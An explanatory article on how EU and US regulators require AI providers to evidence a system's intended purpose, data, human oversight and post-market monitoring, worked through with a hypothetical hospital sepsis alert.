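# Demonstrable Trustworthiness in AI Regulation: How Intent, Data, Oversight and Monitoring Are Evidenced and Checked

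## What regulators want to be shown, and by whom

Demonstrable trustworthiness is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in which the makers and users of a system must show that it deserves trust, using records that someone else can check. Most of these records cover what the system is for (its intent), where its data came from, whether people can really oversee it, and how it performs after release. The main legal example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended it two years later. The Act does not define "demonstrable trustworthiness", but the phrase describes how the law works. Trustworthy AI is among the Act's stated aims, but its duties use the older vocabulary of European product safety law, under which a manufacturer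 must demonstrate that a product meets set requirements before selling it.

The Act regulates AI by risk. It bans a few practices, leaves most AI largely unregulated, and applies its full set of requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are standalone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others are products, or parts of products, that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices.

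### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of a system and the people behind it. Trustworthiness depends on how often the system is right, whether its makers know its limits, and whether they would notice if it began to fail. People can easily trust a system that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is.

A company builds a sepsis alert, software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing this life-threatening reaction to infection. The company trained it on the records of 40,000 admissions to six hospitals and now sells it to a seventh. The seventh hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, of whom 20 (2%) have sepsis and 980 do not.

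Nurses at the seventh hospital may come to trust the alert because colleagues elsewhere speak well of it, which is little evidence of how well it works on their own patients. They may also stop trusting a good alert after a week of false alarms. Experience corrects these attitudes slowly because the 20 cases are spread over every ward and shift, so any one nurse sees very few. A staff survey would measure the nurses' trust quite well, but not how well the alert works on their patients.

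A regulator is worse placed than the nurses to judge the alert. It neither built the alert nor uses it, and the company, which knows most about it, profits from selling it. If the regulator orders the alert off the market, the company can challenge the order, and the regulator then needs reasons that a court can examine. It also has to treat rival companies alike, which it could hardly do if it relied on impressions. So it can act only on evidence that someone can show it, such as test results, data records, logs and the minutes of a decision to change a threshold. As a result, a sound system with poor records will fail the regulator's review, and a mediocre one may pass because its company is good at paperwork. Product law accepts the first error more or less deliberately, because the company is the party best able to keep the records. The second error is the reason for having someone other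 than the company check them.

### From principles to duties

European policy began with principles. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) were the work of a High-Level Expert Group, a panel of advisers that received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it set out seven requirements:

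- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The seven requirements were voluntary. In July 2020, after a pilot, the group published a checklist based on them, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which developers and deployers could fill in themselves. An organisation that did so might learn something about its own system, but it did not have to show anyone its answers. Some of the wording would have been hard to check anyway. Under societal well-being, for instance, AI systems "should benefit all human beings, including future generations", and it is difficult to think of a record that would show whether a sepsis alert meets that requirement.

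The AI Act of 2024 turned part of this programme into law. For high-risk systems, it has articles on data governance, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release, and it assigns each duty to a particular kind of organisation. Article 11 requires a provider to draw up its technical documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" compliance, and clearly enough for authorities and outside assessors to assess compliance themselves. Environmental well-being, however, is left mainly to voluntary codes of conduct for high-risk systems.

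The third document comes from medicines regulation. In January 2026 the EU's medicines regulator and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly issued ten principles, the European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence about a medicine, from laboratory work through clinical trials to manufacturing and safety surveillance after approval. In short form, the ten are:

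1. human-centric design
2. a risk-based approach
3. adherence to standards
4. a clear context of use
5. multidisciplinary expertise
6. data governance and documentation
7. good practice in model design and development
8. risk-based performance assessment
9. life cycle management
10. clear, essential information for users and patients

These principles are not binding either. *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes them as short of formal guidance but a sign that guidance is coming. Most uses of AI in developing medicines also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to *EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI practice* (2026), by Simmons & Simmons, another law firm. The principles probably carry more weight than their status suggests, because a drug company has to convince the regulator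 that a medicine is safe and effective, and a regulator that doubts an AI-generated result can decline to rely on it.

The four kinds of evidence appear in all three documents, but unevenly.

| | Expert group, 2019 | AI Act, high-risk systems | EMA and FDA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No requirement of its own; transparency includes informing people of a system's capabilities and limitations | The intended purpose, which the provider specifies | Principle 4: a well-defined role and scope for the AI |
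| Data | Privacy and data governance, including the quality and integrity of data | Article 10: quality criteria for training, validation and testing data | Principle 6: traceable, verifiable records of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions |
| Oversight | Human agency and oversight | Article 14 for the system's design; Article 26 for the people who use it | Principle 2: oversight in proportion to risk; Principle 8: assessment of the whole system, including human-AI interaction |
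| Monitoring | No requirement of its own; robustness and accountability come nearest | Article 72 for the provider; Article 26 for the deployer | Principle 9: scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation |

Intent and monitoring were added later. An ethical statement can omit them, but an authority deciding whether to approve a product cannot easily do so. Nobody can say how accurate an alert should be until the company says which patients it is for, and a test report from the year of release becomes less informative as the hospital's patients and practices change.

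The kind of oversight expected also changes. The 2019 guidelines focused on human authority and offered three arrangements for it: a person in the loop of each decision, a person "on the loop" who supervises the system's operation, or a person in overall command. Principle 8 of the European Medicines Agency and the FDA treats the person and the software as parts of one system and calls for an assessment of how they perform together. An organisation chart would partly show that a person has authority over the system, but showing how well the two perform together takes an experiment.

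Duties have generally become firmer, but the one on "AI literacy" has been relaxed. The original AI Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of it among their staff. Since the 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support its development, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level in any individual. A list of training courses is now fairly good evidence of compliance, whereas the older wording implied a need to check what staff had learned.

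### Who shows what to whom

The provider has to produce most of the evidence. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the example, this is the company that built the sepsis alert. The seventh hospital is the deployer, because it uses the alert under its own authority. Two kinds of organisation examine the evidence. A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, which demonstrate that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. A market surveillance authority is the public regulator that polices products on the market.

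Before the sale, the company has to satisfy a notified body that both the alert and the company's quality management system meet the requirements. The evidence for the alert is the technical documentation, which records how the company built and tested the system and explains why it complies. The quality management system is the company's set of internal procedures for designing, testing and correcting what it sells. Because the alert is a medical device, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary assessment under device law. The notified body must in turn satisfy a national notifying authority that it is competent and independent.

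A company that sells a hiring tool assesses its own product, without an outside examiner, and keeps the file ready in case an authority asks for it. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union note that, among stand-alone high-risk systems, notified bodies are currently designated only for biometric ones, such as remote face recognition.

When it sells the alert, the company must give the hospital instructions for use that cover what the alert is for, how accurate it is and how staff should oversee it. The Act does not entitle the hospital to the technical documentation. A hospital that wants more information about those 40,000 admissions than the instructions contain has to negotiate for it in the contract.

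Once the alert is running, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor how the alert performs, and keep the logs it controls. It passes relevant findings to the company, which has to collect and analyse such data under a post-market monitoring plan. If the hospital has reason to think the alert is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell both the company and the authority. Each needs the other's information, because the company knows how its software behaved on past admissions to six other hospitals, but only this hospital knows what happened to last month's 20 sepsis patients.

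The market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and order the company to correct or withdraw the alert. For a medical device, this is normally the authority that already polices devices. Under the Act as amended, other public bodies request the documentation through it. For example, if an equality body suspects that the alert misses sepsis more often in one ethnic group, it asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documentation from the company or the hospital where necessary. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask them directly. A patient may complain to the market surveillance authority but has no right under the Act to see the documentation.

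A hospital that substantially modifies the alert, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, may become a provider itself, with a provider's burden of proof. It would then have to answer for software it did not write. Under the amended Article 25, the original company is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must give the hospital sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing where relevant.

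### The dates, and the position of medical devices

As of December 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The legislators' reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on a condition, but the negotiators settled on fixed dates.

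The amending Regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in its title. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the Regulation. This seems inconsistent with the Regulation's footnotes, which date Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

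If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that first sold a sepsis alert in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to more hospitals without producing any of the evidence the Act requires for high-risk systems. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may cover some sales to public hospitals. The example here assumes that the company first markets its sepsis alert after 2 August 2028, so the full set of duties applies from the start.

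That supposition also depends on medical devices staying where they are in the Act, which was disputed during the negotiations. The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, alongside the product's own law, but they apply to products under Section B only as far as the EU writes them into the product's own law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. The industry association MedTech Europe was openly disappointed in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). It had argued for a single route through device law, and it attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

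So the company has to satisfy both device law and the AI Act. A device counts as high-risk under the Act only if device law requires a third party to assess it. Device law generally requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as the alert.

The double burden may not last in its present form. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can replace particular duties under the Act. The duties that can be limited in this way include those on data, documentation and human oversight, but not the Act's article on post-market monitoring. A separate proposal of 16 December 2025 to revise the device regulations could bring a larger change. Its purpose, according to the European Parliament's summary (2025), is to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on manufacturers. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes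 to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move medical devices to Section B. Device law alone would then govern the sepsis alert, except where the Commission expressly applied AI Act requirements to devices.

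## Turning a legal requirement into a check

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. Nobody can test a sepsis alert against this requirement as written, because it contains no number and does not define accuracy for such an alert.

The company first makes a claim about its system that, if true, would satisfy the legal requirement. It then sets an acceptance criterion, the result that would count as good enough, and collects evidence. Finally, an assessor judges whether the evidence meets the criterion.

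### One requirement, worked through

Suppose the company claims that its alert warns staff at general hospitals of sepsis in adult inpatients before staff have begun to treat it. It chooses a detection rate of 80% as its criterion because the checklist nurses use today catches about 65% of cases. A small test could reach 80% by luck, so the company requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) to be at least 80%. It writes all this down, with the date, before running the test.

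The evidence comes from 10,000 past admissions to two hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Of these patients, 200 had sepsis, and the alert flagged 172 of them, or 86%. The confidence interval runs from about 80.5% to 90%, so the alert passes.

The assessor recalculates the rate from the raw results, checks that no patient appears in both the training and the test data, and asks a doctor to confirm a sample of the sepsis diagnoses from the patients' notes. She also compares the time of each alert with the time of the patient's first antibiotic. In 12 of the 172 cases, staff had already started treatment when the alert fired. The claim was about warnings before treatment, so only the other 160 cases count. That lowers the rate from 86%, which the hospital would otherwise have read in the instructions for use, to 80%. The interval runs from about 74% to 85%, so the alert fails.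 Testing more patients would narrow the interval, but if the rate stayed at 80%, the lower end would still fall short. The company has to improve the alert or make a more modest claim.

Detection can't be the only criterion, because an alert that fired for every patient would detect every case. If the alert also fires for 10% of patients without sepsis, the seventh hospital, which has 980 such patients a month, will get 98 false alarms and about 16 useful warnings each month. Deciding whether nurses can manage that ratio requires a judgement about their workload and attention, which can't be made from the test data alone.

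The choice of 80% is the weakest part of the check, because the Act leaves it to the company and it determines much of the result. An assessor can at least ask why the company thinks 80% is enough and whether it chose the figure before it saw the data, since a company that picks its criterion afterwards will nearly always pass.

### Design and operating effectiveness

The detection rate describes the software, but many of the Act's duties concern safeguards that people carry out. To assess these, auditors borrow a distinction from financial auditing. A safeguard has design effectiveness if it would do its job when carried out as written, and operating effectiveness if it did its job over a stated period.

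For example, a company might have a rule that nobody may change the alert's threshold, the risk score at which it fires, until the team has repeated the accuracy test and the head of clinical safety has signed the result. An auditor judges the design by reading the rule, following one change from request to release, and checking whether an engineer could alter the threshold without the signature. If the software allows it, the design is weak even if the engineers are careful.

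To judge how the rule operated, the auditor needs every threshold change from, say, the past year. She should take the list from the software's change history rather than from the folder of signed forms, since a change that bypassed the rule would have left no form. Suppose she finds 14 changes, and three of the test reports are dated after the release. She can then conclude that the rule was sound but the company did not always follow it.

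When there are hundreds of events, auditors check a sample, and finding no failures in it is weaker evidence than it seems. If a safeguard fails 11% of the time, an auditor who examines 25 events at random has about a one in twenty chance of finding no failures.

Operating effectiveness also takes time to show. Before the sale, a notified body can examine how the company's development procedures have worked, because they have already been used. The seventh hospital's procedures for using the alert have not, so on the first day an auditor can judge only their design. Financial auditors distinguish between design and operation in their reports on service companies. A "Type 1" report covers the design of controls at one date, and a "Type 2" report also covers their operation over a period.

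### What the technical documentation must contain

Article 11 requires the company to draw up its technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents under nine headings:

1. a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, its versions, the hardware it runs on, its user interface and the instructions for use
2. a detailed account of its development, including the design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin and labelling of the data, the oversight measures, cybersecurity, and the test procedures, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
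3. how the system works in use, including its limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people and the foreseeable ways it could cause harm
4. why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate for this system
5. the risk management system
6. relevant changes over the system's life
7. the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, where it applied none, a detailed description of how it met the requirements instead
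8. a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally states that the system complies
9. the arrangements for evaluating performance after release, including the post-market monitoring plan

For a medical device, the company compiles one file to cover both device law and the AI Act.

The signed and dated reports under the second heading help an assessor work out when the company set its criterion. The fourth heading comes closest to requiring a defence of the 80%, but a company could answer it by explaining why it measured detection and say little about why it chose that level. Annex IV prescribes what the file must contain, but a company can put something under every heading without connecting any test result to the requirement that result is supposed to satisfy.

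Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, may provide the same elements in a simplified way. The Act requires the Commission to draw up a form for small and micro firms, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended the simplified route to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. This route reduces the paperwork but doesn't change the requirements. A sepsis alert from a twelve-person company must be as accurate as one from a multinational, and the smaller company may find the clinical testing a far heavier burden than the paperwork.

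### Sorting the checks

Annex IV also does not specify which checks a provider should run. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such checks. It groups the Act's duties under eleven headings: the seven requirements of the 2019 expert group, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It then splits each heading into smaller requirements and attaches methods of checking drawn from technical standards, audit manuals and research papers.

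Methods for checking a legal requirement can be sorted by type and by target. A "control" examines a process, for example by checking whether a company keeps its documents under version control, while a "test" measures how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product, and many methods have more than one.

| Target | Example of a control | Example of a test |
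|---|---|---|
| Data | Confirm that the organisation logs every transformation of the data | Look for groups that the dataset under-represents |
| Model | Confirm that standard documentation of the model exists and is current | Compare the model's confidence scores with how often it is right |
| Processes | Confirm that a chart assigns responsibility for each activity | Inject faults into a realistic copy of the working environment |
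| Final product | Confirm that an operator can take control at any time | Watch for anomalies and new hazards while the system runs |

Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary, since controls establish who is accountable and tests show what the system does. However, their catalogue contains 53 controls and only 13 tests, and all seven methods under human oversight are controls. An organisation could complete all seven without measuring how often its staff catch the system's mistakes.

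The catalogue also has no acceptance criteria. Reviewers are told to check whether confidence scores are "appropriately aligned with model performance", but "appropriate" is the word that made Article 15 hard to test. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive or prescriptive, and they deliberately left out sector standards, including the one on risk management for medical devices. They are trying it out with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania on software that detects cyberattacks inside connected vehicles. In that trial, the general check on manual override becomes a check that engineers and operators can overrule the software's decisions.

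### Assurance cases

Somebody has to argue that the alert will work at the seventh hospital, because even a long list of passed checks does not show that it will. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main claim to smaller claims, links each of those to evidence, and states its assumptions. When the main claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

For the sepsis alert, the main claim might be that it is safe and accurate enough for adult inpatients at general hospitals. The supporting claims would be that the alert detects enough cases in time, that false alarms stay at a tolerable level, that staff respond to it, and that the company would notice if it got worse. The test on 10,000 admissions supports the claim about detection only on the assumption that the two test hospitals resemble the seventh. If the seventh hospital takes blood samples less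 often, the alert will have less data and may fire later. Annex IV has no heading for this step in the reasoning, but in an assurance case the company has to write it down, so an assessor can challenge it.

Safety cases are well established in Britain. They became compulsory for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and a National Health Service standard in England requires makers of health software to write one. The AI Act does not require an assurance case, but a company may include one in its file.

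Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in 2011 that the safety case format invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, whereas engineers looking for hazards try to show that it is unsafe. In 2006, for example, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

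Defenders of assurance cases have changed the method in response. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed building the argument from reasons for doubt. For each claim, the people writing the case list what would make it false and then try to rule each item out. For the detection claim, a company would have to write "some alerts may come after treatment has begun", and in trying to rule that out it would have found the 12 late alerts before the assessor did.

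This works well against honest optimism, but less well against a company that lists only the doubts it can dispel, so an outsider needs the right to add others. The bias is not unique to assurance cases, because a company filling in the nine headings of Annex IV has just as much interest in a favourable reading and reveals less of its reasoning. There is little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases help reviewers catch more faults than an ordinary file does.

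### Matching the evidence to the risk

An assurance case makes a company defend its criterion, but does not establish how strict the criterion should be. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) offers a way to decide. It applies to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and sets out seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular use. The FDA adapted the main ideas from an engineering standard for computer simulations of medical devices, which is why they would also fit the sepsis alert fairly well.

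The company first states the question the model will help answer. In one of the FDA's two invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, so it asks which participants are low-risk. Second, it defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope. In this example, the model alone will determine who goes home, based on participants' baseline characteristics and laboratory results.

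The third step is to assess the model risk, which combines two ratings. "Model influence" is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how serious a wrong decision would be. For Drug A, the model's output alone determines the decision, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help, so both ratings are high and the model risk is too.

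The other example, Drug B, is an injectable medicine in vials. An AI camera system inspects how full each vial is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. That seems a little generous. The sample should reveal a machine that underfills a whole batch, but only the camera could catch a single bad vial outside the sample.

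In the fourth step, the company writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility. The plan describes the model, data, training and evaluation. The FDA may ask for very little detail if the model is low-risk, but if it is high-risk, the agency may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter acceptance criteria. Test data should be independent of the data used in development, and every performance estimate needs a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should evaluate the two together. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with its staff early, which also puts the criteria on record before the results exist.

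The company then carries out the plan (step five), reports the results together with any departures from the plan (step six), and determines whether the model is adequate for the use in question (step seven). If the company or the FDA finds that it is not, the company has five options. It can:

- bring in other evidence, so that the model counts for less
- assess the model more rigorously or add development data
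- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- abandon or revise the proposed use

The first option lowers the risk rating without improving the model. For instance, the maker of Drug A could have a doctor review each participant the model selects to go home. This would lower the model's stated influence, but its actual influence would fall only if the doctor sometimes correctly disagreed with the model. The company would need evidence of that as well.

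Under the FDA's method, the same model could face light scrutiny for one question and heavy scrutiny for another. The AI Act instead sets the same requirements for every high-risk system, though providers must take the intended purpose into account when meeting them.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA took comments until April 2025, and its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidance it issued from January to 20 October 2026, contains no final version. *Regulating AI*, an overview in the pharmaceutical trade publication pharmaphorum, predicts that the guidance will be final or nearly final by 2027 or 2028. Even a final version would be a recommendation, so companies could use another approach that satisfied the underlying law.

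### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU usually makes a broad requirement testable through a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. If a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* states that this presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

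Under the presumption, a company can show that it followed the standard instead of having to persuade the notified body that its own reading of "appropriate" is right. An authority that still thinks the alert inadequate has to explain why. Companies may comply in some other way, but must then describe their solution in detail under the seventh heading of Annex IV.

A standard written for every kind of high-risk system can plausibly specify how to choose a metric, how to run the test and what to report, but it is unlikely to set the share of sepsis cases an alert should catch. The sepsis company would probably still have to defend its 80%, though it would have fewer arguments about how it measured the rate.

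So far the presumption helps with little. On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard written to support the Act. EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, Adam Leon Smith expected citation in the Official Journal to bring a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. He also noted that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is not part of the harmonised set.

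A company could follow EN 18286 in full and still sell an alert that misses a third of sepsis cases. The standards that bear more directly on the system itself are further behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), an update from Denmark's national standards body, gave their position on 10 July:

| Subject | Draft | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In public consultation until 30 July |
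| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

After a consultation, the committee works through the comments, the national standards bodies vote, and the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. For EN 18286, the Commission's decision alone took between two and three months. Makers of hiring tools have less room for delay because their deadline falls eight months before the sepsis company's.

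These documents will largely determine what compliance means in practice, so it matters who writes them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies draft them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the case. When opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman recorded the group's objection that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on the AI committee or whose interests its members represent. Minutes of the working group's meetings were not public either, and Corporate Europe Observatory said that large technology companies dominated.

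The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to bring in more civil society groups, and the standards went through a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approved them. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the request two days later. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC.

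## Stating what the system is for

The company that builds a sepsis alert decides what it is for, and most of the other evidence depends on that decision, even though a standard may set how the alert is measured. In the test on 10,000 admissions, the same software, used on the same patients, had a detection rate of 86% if its purpose was to spot sepsis and 80% if its purpose was to spot sepsis before treatment began.

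The AI Act builds this dependence into its definitions. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. CMS's *EU AI Act Questions and Answers*, a law firm guide, explains that Article 10 also requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative "in view of the intended purpose". The records of 40,000 adults may be excellent for an alert meant for adults but nearly useless for one meant for children. Article 14 directs human oversight at the risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs different information from a doctor choosing an antibiotic.

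### Three legal terms for purpose

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales material and statements. If the company limits the alert to adults in its technical documentation but advertises "sepsis detection for every patient" at a trade fair, an authority could hold that the intended purpose includes children, for whom the company would have no evidence.

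White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), another law firm's guide, criticizes the Act for not making clear whose intention matters, and whether someone must state it in advance or an authority can infer it. The first criticism seems overstated, since the definition names the provider. The second is fair, and the Commission has since tried to address it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would have providers describe the scope of a system's use unambiguously. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption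 against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. In its commentary *Intentionality Unlocked*, EPD, a network of pro-democracy organisations, expected the Commission to adopt them by the end of 2026.

US medical device law uses the term "intended use" and allows more inference. Under the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the term refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can all show that intent. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) explains that a rule change that year ended the central role of promotional claims, so the FDA can now rely on any relevant evidence. Suppose a company calls its software a "ward dashboard" but builds it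 around the blood tests doctors use to diagnose sepsis, and sells it only to sepsis teams. The FDA could treat it as a sepsis device even if no advertisement mentioned sepsis.

Drug regulators use a third term, the "context of use" from the FDA's framework for model credibility. Each context of use is tied to one question, so the same model can have several contexts. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) also bases risk partly on the context of use. The agency wants companies to test a model on newly generated data from a representative setting or population before using it for something as important as the main result of a late-stage trial.

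| | Intended purpose (EU AI Act) | Intended use (US device law) | Context of use (drug regulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A system on the market | A device on the market | A model's role in answering one question |
| Who settles it | The provider, through everything it publishes or files about the system | The company states it, but the FDA can infer a different one | The company proposes it, and the regulator can question it before relying on the result |
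| Where an auditor looks | Instructions, sales material, statements, technical documentation | The same kinds of document, plus the design and the way the company distributes the device | The assessment plan, trial protocol or statistical analysis plan |

### Writing a statement that someone can test

A real sepsis product illustrates the detail regulators expect. In April 2024 the FDA (2024) authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, an entry in the consultancy's database of device decisions, gives the FDA's description of this class of software. Under that description, the software is not to be the sole factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis, or to be used to monitor how a patient responds to treatment.

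The product's own statement is narrower. According to Innolitics, the software uses up to 22 predetermined inputs from a patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of four risk categories, which helps staff assess the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. It is for patients in whom staff already suspect sepsis and for whom they have ordered a blood culture, so an auditor could check the hospital's laboratory orders to see whether staff were using it on the right patients. The FDA's class allows for alarms, but *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*, an article in the trade magazine CLP, notes that this product "is not an alert system", so a hospital that connected the score to its nurses' pagers would be using it outside its stated purpose.

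The company in the running example might start with this sentence: "The alert uses advanced AI to help clinicians identify patients at risk of sepsis and improve outcomes." An auditor can check little more than that the software produces alerts and that the patients it flags have sepsis more often than other patients do. An alert that caught only 30% of cases would pass both checks. She can't test "improve outcomes" because the company hasn't said which outcomes it means, what they are compared with, or over what period.

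A precise version covers the users, the patients, the setting, the inputs, the decision that the alert supports, the exclusions and the misuse the company foresees:

> The alert warns the responsible nurse that an adult inpatient on a general medical or surgical ward may have sepsis that staff have not yet begun to treat. Every hour it calculates a risk score from six vital signs and five blood results in the hospital's electronic record, using blood results no more than 24 hours old. The nurse uses the warning to decide whether to call a doctor to examine the patient. The alert is not for patients under 18, pregnant patients or patients in intensive care. It does not recommend treatment, and the absence of a warning does not rule out sepsis. The company expects that some staff will still be reassured when there is no warning, and that some managers will want to compare wards by their number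 of alerts.

| Element | What an auditor can now test |
|---|---|
| Users | Whether warnings reach the responsible nurse, and whether the company tried the alert with nurses or only with doctors |
| Patients | Whether the training and test patients were adults on such wards, and how accurate the alert is for groups among them, such as people over 80 |
| Setting | Whether the hospital's wards resemble those in the test |
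| Inputs | How often the hospital has blood results less than 24 hours old, and what the alert does without them |
| Decision supported | Whether warnings come before treatment and early enough for a doctor's examination to matter |
| Exclusions | Whether the software blocks use on excluded patients or the instructions merely advise against it |
| Foreseeable misuse | Whether nurses check patients without a warning less often once the alert is running |

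The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A company that lists such misuses can look for them, though it may be reluctant to write the list because it reads like an admission. After an accident, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a misuse it had listed, such as nurses taking an alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

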